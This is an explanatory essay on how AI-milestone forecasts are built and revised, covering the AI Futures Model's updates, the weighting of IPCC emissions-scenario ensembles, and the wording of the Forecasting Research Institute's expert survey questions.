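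Kwa's median of 2032 is close to the median Lifland gave in December 2025 for the Automated Coder, and Kwa concluded that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. This suggests that most of the 33 parameters do not matter much for the date. But Kwa based the smaller model on the larger one. Both use effective compute and an S-shaped curve for automation, and Kwa chose a path for computing power after 2030 that approximates the one in the AI Futures Model. If computing power grows more slowly than that, both dates will be too early.

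Statistics gives a way to put a size on this. Suppose that n models have errors of the same typical size, with a correlation of ρ between any two of them. Averaging the models multiplies the typical error by

√(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n).

The error falls by 29% if the two models' errors are independent, but by only 6% if their correlation is 0.75. The actual correlation is unknown, though the models' common origin makes a high value more plausible than a low one. Their results also match less closely than the dates suggest, because a company might have an Automated Coder well before AI could do 99% of all its research.

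### How much of each revision came from data

The AI Futures Model was itself a revision. With every parameter at its median, the earlier simulation had put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential, and the new model put it in December 2031. AI Futures Project traced the five-year delay to these causes:

| Cause | Delay |
|---|---|
| 80% time horizons grew more slowly than expected | 0.6 years |
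| Other changes to parameter estimates | about 0.4 years |
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | about 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | about 1 year |

New time horizon measurements account for about an eighth of the delay. Changes to the model's structure, such as properly accounting for diminishing returns to software research, added three years. AI Futures Project acknowledged that these improvements moved its forecast more than the new evidence did.

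In 2026 the dates moved earlier again. These are the forecasters' own medians for the Automated Coder, after any adjustments to the model's output:

| | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Halstead | | | January 2029 |

(Lifland's December median is half a year earlier here than in the original announcement.)

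AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. METR had released its enlarged task suite, and new models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had stayed on the fast trend. Lifland cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, and Kokotajlo cut it to 4. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

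AI Futures Project did not divide Kokotajlo's change between the two causes, but simple arithmetic gives a rough split. On an exponential trend that starts from a three-hour horizon, reaching three working years takes 11 doublings, or 60 months at 5.5 months each. At four months each, it takes 44 months, and lowering the requirement to one working year reduces that to 38. The faster doublings account for about 70% of the 22-month difference, or about 60% if the requirement is changed first. The actual revision was smaller, roughly a year and a half, because Kokotajlo's settings also included superexponential growth.

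More than half of Kokotajlo's April revision came from a quantity that METR measures, and the rest came from a forecaster's impression of what a new model could do. That impression is also evidence, but nobody else can check how many months it should move the forecast.

### From time horizons to uplift and revenue

By August the authors no longer wanted to rely on the time horizon alone. They could not say which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about superexponential growth. In December Kokotajlo had asked whether the required horizon was one month or 100 years. Those answers are ten doublings apart, which is more than three years if each doubling takes four months.

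Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder requires. One uses the revenue of the leading AI developer. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Each forecaster weighted the three methods, giving uplift the most weight, and the program combined the three distributions.

In a simplified version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. An uplift of one means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting one leaves AI's contribution. If U is the present uplift, U* the uplift from an Automated Coder, and D the doubling time, then

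time remaining = D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1)).

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and a target of 20. Reaching the target takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Raising the target to 32, the median in the full model, adds only about three and a half months. This low sensitivity to the target is the main advantage over using the time horizon, where the target could be off by ten doublings.

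The weakest input is the present uplift, the factor by which AI already speeds up work. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold speedup on average. They probably overestimated it, but if they always overestimate AI's contribution by the same factor, the doubling time of that contribution is still correct. AI Futures Project derived a doubling time of about 3.5 months from such surveys.

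| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | March 2029 | April 2030 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 |

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date. Kokotajlo had chosen the parameters without working out the results, and became slightly more confident because the methods agreed. This was a fairer test than comparing two finished models, but all three methods used the same AI Futures Model, and the same person chose the settings for each. With a correlation of 0.75 between their errors, averaging three methods reduces the typical error by 9%. AI Futures Project conceded that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also looked at the simplified uplift model's results before setting the uplift parameters.

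The August revision also clarified whether the forecasts allow for a deliberate slowdown in AI development. Some of the forecasters had been assuming there would be none, while their documentation implied that they allowed for one. They now forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Estimating the chance that something will actually happen therefore requires including the chance of a slowdown. If that is 20%, and a slowdown would certainly prevent an Automated Coder by November 2027, Kokotajlo's 50% becomes 40%.

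The authors did not say how much of the August change came from new data and how much from the new methods. They described the change as small, though Kokotajlo's median moved by more than half a year. Lifland's distribution still had a long tail, with a 10th percentile of June 2027 and a 90th of October 2070. AI Futures Project said that another year of data should reduce the uncertainty on average, but that the uncertainty could grow if the milestone began to look further away. Computing power and staff grow more slowly in later years, so each step of progress would take longer.

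### Keeping only the runs that fit

The newest revision, from November 2026, followed a METR report on how fast Anthropic was progressing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took the report to imply that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three.

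They kept the August parameter distributions but discarded every simulated trajectory that did not match the November speedup of 1.7. In the remaining runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 made the median later, because runs that meet both conditions have slower growth than runs that meet only the November condition.

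Discarding runs is a crude form of Bayes' rule that leaves a trajectory's weight unchanged if it fits the evidence and sets it to zero if it doesn't. This suits a precise measurement, but METR's researchers had said that they would not be surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and AI was only part of the cause. If their report was ten times as likely when AI's speedup was at least 1.7 as when it was smaller, the fast trajectories would go from 4% of the weight to 29%. Bringing them to half would take a factor of 24.

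The filter also relies on the same model that gave the reported outcome a chance of less than 4%. That outcome may have been bad luck, but it may also mean that some of the model's formulas are wrong, and the remaining runs use the same formulas. In the median run that passed the filter, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026. Researchers could check that directly, and if it is false, February 2027 loses much of its support. The authors looked for reasons why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

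They also used evidence besides the filter. Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, the trend in the share of Anthropic's work that AI does gave late 2027, and employees' reports of uplift gave mid-2028. They all now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. Lifland's median had been about 2030. This time the change came mostly from data, though there was very little of it. They named METR's report as the biggest single influence, but according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic had redacted the report's most important evidence.

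It also undercut Lifland's reason for adding time to the model's dates. In August, Lifland had again pointed out that 2030 looked like a better estimate for the superhuman coder than the earlier model's December 2028. Three months later, Lifland expected an AI that could do all of AI research, including coding, in 2027.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than these forecasts assume, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google.

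Mowshowitz also thought that much of the change should have come months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been open about how fast they were moving. Kokotajlo's December forecast gives that complaint some support, because he mentioned having private information and expecting the next revision to bring the dates forward. A probability should already reflect what the forecaster expects to learn, so someone who expects to raise the chance of an early date next month has a reason to raise it today.

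## Collections of published scenarios and how to weight them

A simulation draws its trajectories from distributions that a forecaster chose. A forecaster can also build an ensemble from published scenarios, but the number of scenarios of each kind then depends on who wrote them and why. Climate researchers have examined this problem in the most detail because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, takes many of its headline figures from such collections.

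Some of those figures are the years in which scenarios cross a threshold. A scenario reaches net zero, for example, in the year when people remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they emit. The threshold is zero net emissions, and the window ends in 2100. The counting works as it does for an AI milestone, except that emissions fall to the threshold instead of rising to it.

### The IPCC's database

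IPCC authors asked research teams to submit scenarios for the sixth assessment. The resulting database holds 3,131 scenarios from 191 modelling frameworks, according to *AR6 Scenario Explorer and Database presented by Edward Byers (IIASA)*, a page from the IAMC, a consortium of groups that build integrated assessment models. The global scenarios come almost entirely from these models, which combine the economy, energy, land use and the climate.

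Submission was voluntary, and teams that had published more scenarios could submit more. *Using large ensembles of climate change mitigation scenarios for robust insights* (Guivarch, Le Gallic and colleagues, 2022) calls such a collection an unstructured ensemble. In a structured ensemble, researchers vary the inputs systematically or run the same few scenarios through several models. Climate researchers also use the term "ensemble of opportunity" for a collection of whatever scenarios happened to exist.

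The IPCC used only part of the database for its global findings. Teams had submitted 2,304 global scenarios, of which 1,686 passed checks such as whether they matched recent emissions. The IPCC could estimate warming for 1,202 of these, and 97 of those kept it to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot. The medians of those 97 became the headline figures for that target.

More than 50 models had contributed to the database, but only 13 supplied any of the 1,202 scenarios. Four models produced two-thirds of these scenarios, and almost half came from one study. CICERO's *Uneven representation of scenarios in IPCC report can lead to biased recommendations* points out that most of the models belong to European institutions.

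### Leaving out one model at a time

In *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings*, Sognnaes and Peters (2025) measured how much this imbalance matters by recalculating 27 of the IPCC's medians for 1.5 °C, leaving out one model or one study each time. A study can use several models. REMIND, the model with the most scenarios, supplied 41 of the 97 scenarios, and MESSAGE supplied 20. The largest study, ENGAGE, supplied 25.

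| How the median is calculated | Net-zero year for all greenhouse gases |
|---|---|
| Every scenario counts equally | 2098 |
| Without MESSAGE | 2086 |
| Without REMIND | After 2100 |
| Without ENGAGE | 2084 |
| Every model counts equally | After 2100 |
| Every study counts equally | 2085 |

The median net-zero date moves so easily because it lies at the edge of the window. Only 50 of the 97 scenarios reach net zero by 2100, and the median is the 49th to do so. Removing any four of those 50 would push it past 2100. The median among the 50 alone is 2071. dynomight's ten-year threshold had the same weakness, since only 54% of the curves reached it.

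ENGAGE has a large effect on the median because many of its scenarios were designed to stay above net zero until 2100. That design reflects a choice about what to study, but taking the median counts it as evidence about the date of net zero.

The figures for 2030 depend more on the choice of model. Across all 97 scenarios, the median cut in greenhouse gases between 2019 and 2030 is 43%, which governments wrote into the 2022 Sharm el-Sheikh climate agreement. Without REMIND, the median is 50%, because REMIND's scenarios cut emissions slowly at first and faster later. The median for scenarios that limit warming to 2 °C is 21%, so leaving out one model moves the result by almost a third of the gap between the medians for the two climate targets. For coal use in 2050, leaving it out moves the result by about the whole gap.

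Removing any one of the three large contributors hardly changes some results. For example, the median year for reaching net-zero emissions of carbon dioxide alone is 2052 with all the scenarios and 2051 or 2052 with one of the three removed. This is partly luck, because REMIND and MESSAGE both lie close to the median. Several other models give quite different years but contributed too few scenarios to shift the median.

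### Equal votes for models or for studies

One possible remedy is to give every model the same total weight, so that each scenario's weight is one divided by the number of scenarios from its model. The only scenario from a small model would then count 41 times as much as one from REMIND. Studies can be weighted equally in the same way, but this moves the net-zero date in the opposite direction, because REMIND's scenarios tend to reach net zero before the median date and those from the ENGAGE study tend to reach it after.

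A pollster whose sample contains too many pensioners can correct it because the census gives their true share. Scenarios have no such census, and Sognnaes and Peters ask whether the sample should represent every plausible scenario, including those nobody has modelled, or every published one. Neither rule helps with models missing from the collection.

Equal weighting makes more sense in physical climate science, where many models run the same experiment and their differences show how uncertain the answer is. The teams whose scenarios are in the IPCC's database often answered different questions. One team estimated what it would cost to avoid overshooting a target, and another examined what would happen if renewable energy kept getting cheaper. The spread between their results therefore reflects both disagreement about the world and differences in the questions.

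A collection of AI forecasts could be weighted by forecaster or by model. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead each run the AI Futures Model with their own settings. Counting their results as three forecasts, one per forecaster, gives the formulas they share triple weight. Counting them as one, because they come from the same model, discards the differences between the forecasters' judgements.

Sognnaes and Peters would rather have the IPCC report full ranges and explain how the results depend on assumptions. They also suggest calling a finding robust only if it differs more between climate targets than between models and studies. Someone forecasting an AI milestone could adapt this test by removing each source in turn and checking whether the crossing year moves by more than the effect being discussed.

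### Relevance, quality and diversity

Researchers who leave scenarios out of a collection are already weighting them, with weights of one and zero. For a 2018 report, for example, the IPCC's authors dropped 13 scenarios from one modelling group when they calculated emissions statistics, because the emissions were virtually the same in all of them. They kept the 13 for other parts of the report. Beath, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, turn such decisions into a formula:

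weight = R × Q / D.

R measures relevance and Q measures quality, both from 0 to 1. D starts at 1 and rises with the number of similar scenarios in the collection. Dividing each weight by the total makes the weights sum to one.

A scenario's relevance, R, depends on the question. In their main example, Beath and colleagues set R to 1 for scenarios that meet the temperature target and 0 for the rest. R can also fall gradually as a scenario moves further past a limit, so that one just over it still gets some weight. Another version, for users who want to avoid risk, favours scenarios that stay well below the limit. That weight expresses a preference and is unrelated to how likely the scenario is.

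For quality, they compare each scenario with known values, such as emissions in 2019 and electricity from nuclear power in 2020. If d is the difference from the known value and s is the interquartile range of those differences (the width of the middle half), the score is

exp(−(d / s)²).

A perfect match scores 1, and a scenario that misses by s scores 0.37. The general framework multiplies the scores for different criteria, so one very poor score can almost eliminate a scenario. The version applied to the IPCC's database adds them instead, so good scores can compensate for a bad one. For AI trajectories, a quality score could check whether a curve passes through METR's measurements. This would catch curves that miss the measurements, but it could not distinguish between curves that fit them and then diverge.

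The third weight deals with near-copies. To compare two scenarios, Beath and colleagues take one variable, such as carbon dioxide emissions, and note the difference between the two paths at ten-year steps. They square the differences, average them, and take the square root to get a distance S. They then calculate

D = 1 + Σ bₙ × exp(−(Sₙ / σₙ)²),

adding up over all the other scenarios and all the variables n. The importance of each variable is bₙ, and these values sum to one. The radius σₙ sets how close two paths must be to count as similar. For carbon dioxide, it is 2.75 billion tonnes a year.

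For two scenarios with no other neighbours, the formula gives these weights before rescaling:

| Distance between them | Weight of each | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Half the radius | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| The radius | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| Twice the radius | 0.98 | 1.96 |

This weighting fixes the problem in the ten-curve example, where redrawing one early curve as two raised the chance of reaching the milestone by 2030 from 30% to 36%. If the two copies are nearly identical and the other curves are far apart, each copy gets half the weight of a single curve and the chance returns to 30%. If the copies are one radius apart, the chance is 33%.

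### Choosing the radius and the variables

The radius σ changes the weights only at intermediate values. If it is tiny, no two scenarios count as similar, and if it is huge, they all do, so every scenario gets the same weight in either case. Beath and colleagues based σ on the distances between different models' results for the same scenario. Those distances vary a lot, and the team chose a value towards the low end that had some effect on every variable.

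They also had to choose the variables, and began with 15 in four groups, covering emissions, the economy, energy, and methods of cutting emissions. Several of these move together, so using them all would count some similarities twice. For example, carbon dioxide emissions and coal use have a correlation of 0.8. The researchers grouped the related variables, kept one from each group, and gave the remaining eight equal importance.

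With these choices, applying only the diversity weight moves the median year of net-zero greenhouse gases for the 97 scenarios from 2098 to 2088. Over the 50 that reach net zero by 2100, the median moves only from 2071 to 2068, and the median year of net-zero carbon dioxide moves by less than a year. Much of the ten-year shift therefore comes from how few scenarios reach net zero near 2098, which lets a small change in weights move the median by many years.

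The supplement to *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* tests four sets of variables, each with five values of the radius. Weighting moves the net-zero date for greenhouse gases earlier in every combination. Other results, such as the use of gas in the 1.5 °C scenarios, can move in either direction. But when Beath and colleagues removed models or projects one at a time, the median net-zero year varied more with the new weights than without them. The shift to an earlier date looks reliable, but its size depends heavily on which scenarios are in the collection.

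Models that contributed many scenarios also keep most of their influence under the diversity weights. Weighting each model by its share of the 97 scenarios gives an effective number of models below 4.6, although 13 models passed the checks for the whole database. The diversity weights raise that number by only about a tenth.

Applying the method to AI time horizons would also require choosing between a linear and a logarithmic scale, since two curves could be nearly identical on one and far apart on the other. On a linear scale, the distance between two steep curves would depend almost entirely on their last few years, when the horizons are longest. A logarithmic scale would give a twofold difference the same weight in 2027 as in 2040.

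### Copies or agreement

The formula reduces the weight of similar scenarios whether they were copied or reached independently. If ten teams with separate evidence arrive at the same path, each team's scenario gets a tenth of the weight of a unique one, just as each of ten copies from one team would. Beath and colleagues acknowledge that near-identical scenarios from different models may not be redundant. A scenario with strange assumptions has few neighbours, so it keeps nearly its full weight. Beath and colleagues warn that using diversity weights alone could encourage people to write scenarios at the edge of what is realistic.

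Diversity weights would badly distort an ensemble in which the clustering reflects how likely the forecaster thinks each outcome is. Suppose a forecaster who puts 60% on the current trend draws 50 curves, of which 30 are almost identical and the other 20 all differ. Diversity weights would count the 30 curves as one of 21, cutting the trend's weight from 60% to about 5%. Simulation runs should also cluster around the outcomes the forecaster thinks are likely. Diversity weights suit collections whose clustering comes from contributors' habits.

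Someone could also use reweighting to get the answer they want, by trying several of the many possible settings and publishing the one that supports their case. Beath and colleagues therefore insist that users report and justify their weights. A forecaster of AI milestones could reduce the temptation by fixing the weights before calculating any crossing years.

### Paths chosen to meet a target

No weighting can turn the net-zero dates into forecasts, because many of the scenarios begin with a limit on total emissions for the century and the model then works out a path that stays within it. Five of the MESSAGE scenarios raise this limit from 400 to 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in steps of 50. A modeller who tightens the limit can expect an earlier net-zero date, even with no new evidence about what governments will do.

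The IPCC then selected the 97 scenarios because they meet the 1.5 °C target. Their median estimates when emissions would reach net zero if the world met that target, but not how likely the world is to meet it. *Spread in climate policy scenarios unravelled* lists climate targets among the three main causes of the differences between scenarios. Counting how many scenarios in the whole database reach net zero by 2050 would not give a probability either, since the count would depend on how many teams had studied strict targets.

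Selecting scenarios by outcome can also change which models are represented. Guivarch and colleagues note that some collections contained paths to the strictest targets only from the most optimistic models. Models that could not produce such a path are left out, so the target looks easier to reach than it would if the failed attempts were counted.

Simulations of AI time horizons mostly run forwards from current measurements, so their crossing years follow from the assumptions rather than being set in advance. Written AI scenarios are closer to the climate case. An author who wants to explore how governments might handle AGI in 2030 has to make it arrive by then, so every scenario in a collection of such stories would cross by 2030. People who expect little to happen may also be less inclined to write a scenario.

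### The dispute of 2001

Climate researchers argued about probabilities for scenarios long before anyone reweighted them. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES). Nebojša Nakićenović's team, which wrote the report, held that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them and that the full range best described the uncertainty.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that people given scenarios without probabilities will tend to treat them as equally likely. As the IPCC (2007) later summarised this side of the debate, decision-makers will assign probabilities anyway, but without the techniques that experts can use to control known biases. Some climate modellers did assume in 2001 that 35 of the SRES scenarios were equally likely, because they needed a distribution of future warming. Two decades later,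 the IPCC still weighted every scenario equally when it calculated medians.

Stephen Schneider's argument also depended on a threshold, since the odds of dangerous warming changed with the assumptions behind the count. A later example on his website, from 2003, illustrates this by combining two SRES scenarios, one that relies heavily on fossil fuels and one with rapid technological change, with three values for climate sensitivity (how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases). The three values are the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of one estimate. In the fossil-fuel scenario, warming passes 3.5 °C before 2100 with the middle and high values, so by that estimate the chance of passing the threshold is between 50% and 90%. In the other scenario, warming exceeds the threshold by far less.

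To get a single probability, someone must still weight the two scenarios. Suppose the chance of passing 3.5 °C were 70% in the fossil-fuel scenario and 20% in the other. With the same physics, the combined chance would be 45% if the two scenarios were equally likely, 60% if the fossil-fuel scenario were four times as likely as the other, and 30% if it were a quarter as likely.

Nakićenović and Arnulf Grübler replied in *Nature* that emissions scenarios do not have probabilities of this kind, because the scenarios depend on people's choices. Scientists can estimate physical quantities such as climate sensitivity from observations, but they have no comparable record for future policies and technologies.

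The reply is persuasive about measured frequencies but goes too far if it rules out degrees of belief. Bookmakers give odds on elections, which also depend on human choices. Emissions over a century are harder to predict than an election because there are few similar cases to learn from, and people who read the forecast may change their plans in response. Those are reasons to treat the probabilities as tentative. Schneider's point about readers applies whether or not good probabilities exist, since anyone choosing the height of a sea wall will give some scenarios more weight than others.

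### Using scenarios without agreeing on the odds

Nakićenović later co-wrote a proposal for making decisions without settling the argument. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakićenović and colleagues, 2004) recommends starting with the available plans and looking for futures in which each one fails. A computer can generate thousands of cases and sort them by whether the plan does well. Analysts then look for cheap ways to protect against the bad cases and ask how likely those cases would have to be before a different plan became better.

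This approach still uses probabilities. Lempert and colleagues distinguish factual claims, such as that high climate sensitivity is less likely than low, from calculations of what follows from a given set of weights. People who disagree about the distribution can still accept a calculation such as "this policy is better under any distribution that puts most of its weight above 3.5 °C".

Three of the ten AI curves reach the milestone by 2030. If preparing for the milestone costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, preparing is worthwhile when the chance by 2030 is above 10%. The chance is above 10% as long as no curve counts more than about 3.8 times as much as another. If preparing costs a quarter of the loss, the chance must be above 25%, and that is certain only if no curve counts more than about 1.3 times as much as another. The decision then depends on weights that reasonable forecasters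 could dispute.

Lempert and colleagues do not claim to avoid subjective judgement. Someone still chooses the models, the input ranges and the plans to compare, and the analysis will miss any weakness that appears only in futures nobody generated. They also accept that ordinary probabilities are probably more useful when scientists understand the problem well or when there are few ways to hedge.

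Another compromise is to give probabilities only for what happens once people have made their choices. Van Vuuren and Riahi (2014) doubted that anyone could put a probability on strict climate policy, but found it much easier to assign probabilities assuming such a policy exists. They proposed writing separate scenarios for the hard-to-quantify factors and running a simulation within each. AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts are conditional in a similar way, because they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

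## Surveys that ask experts to weight written scenarios

Counting the scenarios in a published collection partly measures what their writers chose to study. A researcher can instead write a few scenarios and ask experts to divide the probability among them, as the Forecasting Research Institute has tried with AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel (LEAP) of 339 experts who answer forecasting questions every month. The panel includes highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

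### Three versions of 2030

In the panel's first survey, in the summer of 2025, experts read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. Each was about a page long and covered tasks ranging from scientific research to housework.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take an expert eight hours | Almost all that take up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
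| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Fast improvements in fields such as solar cells, but no revolutions | Years of research done in days, weeks or months |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels that could win a Pulitzer |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do it in any US home, as fast as most people | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |
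| Driving | No car can drive everywhere a person can | Such robotaxis exist | They are 99.9% safer than human drivers |

A capability counts if AI can do the task about as reliably as a professional, at a cost no higher than the professional's pay, even if nobody uses AI for that task.

### A share of votes is not a probability

Murphy and colleagues then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 "as best matching the general level of AI progress". The average expert answered 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate. In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues presented these figures as the chance of each scenario and used the 23% to argue that most experts reject the short timelines of AI company leaders.

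Critics pointed out online that the experts had predicted how a future panel would vote, not how likely each scenario was. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

The size of the error depends on how much the panel will disagree in 2030. Let p be the chance that progress really is rapid, a the share of panelists who will call it rapid if it is, and b the share who will call it rapid if it isn't. The expected share is then

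p × a + (1 − p) × b.

The survey's answer is sure to equal p only if the panel is unanimous and right. If a is 80% and b is 15%, an answer of 23% implies a p of about 12%. With a more reliable panel, where a is 95% and b is 5%, the same answer implies a p of 20%. If a is 80% and b is 20%, it implies a p of 5%.

The best answer depends on the scoring rule. In the example with a p of 12%, the share will turn out to be either 80% or 15%. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best answer is the probability-weighted average, 23%. If the penalty is the size of the error, the best answer is 15%, because that outcome is much more likely.

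Few people probably worked this out in the middle of a survey. One superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading the question as the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. The institute's own researchers had also described the results as probabilities, so other panelists probably made similar mistakes. The 23% therefore mixes answers to different questions in unknown proportions.

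### The institute's reply

A co-author of the report at first defended calling the answers probabilities, but agreed to add that they were about which scenario would match best. After further criticism, the institute corrected the text, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the rapid scenario fits best.

The institute still defended asking how a future panel would vote, because it can compare those predictions with the panel's actual vote in December 2030. Nobody can score an opinion about whether progress was "rapid". One of its researchers also replied that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

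Scoring is a good reason to ask respondents about the panel's verdict, but a survey can ask the direct question too. The same survey asked for the probability that AI's impact by 2040 would reach various levels, from a "technology of the month" to an event on the scale of the rise of humans. Murphy and colleagues said in advance that they would never score those answers. One critic suggested asking for both the probability of each scenario and the panel's likely verdict, which would also show how much respondents trust the panel.

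The verdict will also depend on which experts vote. Murphy and colleagues told respondents that computer scientists made up 40% of the experts, but in the February 2026 wave they made up 22% (51 of 231). The institute has promised to recruit a panel with the original mix if the membership changes significantly.

### Whether three scenarios are enough

Another complaint was that the slow scenario already assumes a lot of progress. A critic put the chance of AI reaching it by 2030 at well under one in a thousand, and said the survey had no option for people who expected less progress. The institute answered that a world with less progress would still match the slow scenario best.

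That makes the three options exhaustive, but it changes what they mean. "Slow" covers every future from a complete standstill to just short of halfway to the moderate scenario, and "rapid" has no upper limit. The 28% therefore applies to that whole "slow" range, not specifically to the robots and software the slow scenario describes. Murphy and colleagues' summary describes this option as a plateau close to current abilities, which is hard to reconcile with a scenario in which robots load dishwashers in people's homes. Some respondents took the opposite view from the critic and thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025.

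The number of options may also affect the answers, since people in experiments tend to spread probability over whatever categories they are offered. Splitting "slow" into "no progress" and "some progress" might have raised the total probability respondents gave to slow outcomes.

### Asking for a probability

The institute and its partners used the same three scenarios in an economic survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. This time, respondents gave the probability that each scenario "will be the most commonly selected option" among a panel of experts (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). The survey opened before the criticism appeared, so the new wording was probably not a response to it.

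The two questions can have very different answers. Someone certain that the panel would split 30%, 48% and 22% should now give the moderate scenario 100%. On average, the 69 economists gave 39% to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. Karger and colleagues had shown respondents the earlier results, correctly described as predicted shares of the panel, and respondents may have started from those figures.

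The new answers are at least probabilities, though of the panel's verdict rather than of the scenario itself. Suppose an economist thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance of happening, and that the panel has a 90% chance of recognising it if it happens and a 5% chance of wrongly seeing it if it doesn't. The economist should answer 13.5%. Karger and colleagues told respondents to allow for disagreement about which scenario had happened, yet they too describe the results as the probability that a scenario best fits the real world.

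In February 2026, LEAP's panel answered a shortened version of this survey. These are the medians:

| Group | People | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 54 | 25% | 50% | 20% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 126 | 20% | 55% | 23% |
| Computer scientists | 51 | 25% | 51% | 15% |
| All experts | 231 | 24% | 50% | 20% |
| Superforecasters | 55 | 26% | 54% | 15% |
| Public | 706 | 28% | 49% | 20% |

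The rows may not add up to 100% because each median is calculated separately. Answers vary more within each group than between groups. The middle half of all the experts gave the rapid scenario a probability between 10% and 30%.

The median economist in the longer survey gave rapid progress a 10% chance, half what the median economist in LEAP gave it. Karger and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from who was surveyed or when, since many of the longer survey's answers came in months earlier. Because both the samples and the dates differed, we can't tell from these figures how much economists had changed their minds.

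### What a story adds to a threshold

A bare threshold, such as an eight-hour time horizon, is easy to check but leaves open what else AI could do by then. A written scenario gives respondents a fuller picture of the world, which is useful for questions about consequences. Karger and colleagues asked respondents to forecast economic growth under each of their three scenarios. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.0% a year up to 2030 with slow AI progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress.

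Weighting these figures by the economists' average probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as their forecast without any scenario. They match partly because the researchers asked people with inconsistent answers to revise them. Doubling the weight on rapid progress from 14% to 28%, and taking the difference from slow progress, would raise the growth forecast by less than 0.2 percentage points. The scenarios also let Karger and colleagues separate two sources of disagreement about the long-run economy. They found that experts disagreed mainly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than of how capable AI would become.

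The drawback is that the parts of a scenario may not arrive together, so panelists who agree on every fact about AI could still choose different scenarios. Karger and colleagues list five parts: research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. In 2030, AI might match the rapid scenario in research and problem-solving, the moderate one in creativity and agency, and the slow one in robotics. A panelist who averages the five would choose "moderate". One who cares most about science would choose "rapid", and one who works on robots might choose "slow".

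Requiring every feature to match would be worse, because if each of the five had an independent 50% chance of reaching the moderate level, all five would reach it only 3% of the time. "Best matching" avoids this problem, but each panelist must decide how much each feature counts.

The features also advance at different speeds. Going from half of eight-hour software jobs to almost all five-day ones takes about 2.3 doublings of the time horizon to account for the longer jobs. If "almost all" means an 80% success rate, it takes another two to two and a half doublings, because 80% horizons are a quarter to a sixth as long as 50% horizons. At METR's two estimates of the doubling time, seven months and 131 days, the slow and moderate scenarios are therefore between one and a half and three years apart on software. The real gap could be longer, because freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks.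 There is no evidence that household robots will progress from the slow scenario to the moderate one in the same time.

Shorter definitions can also be inconsistent. In LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and could cost up to five times as much as human labour. But the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a higher standard of skill in a footnote, which defines AGI as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

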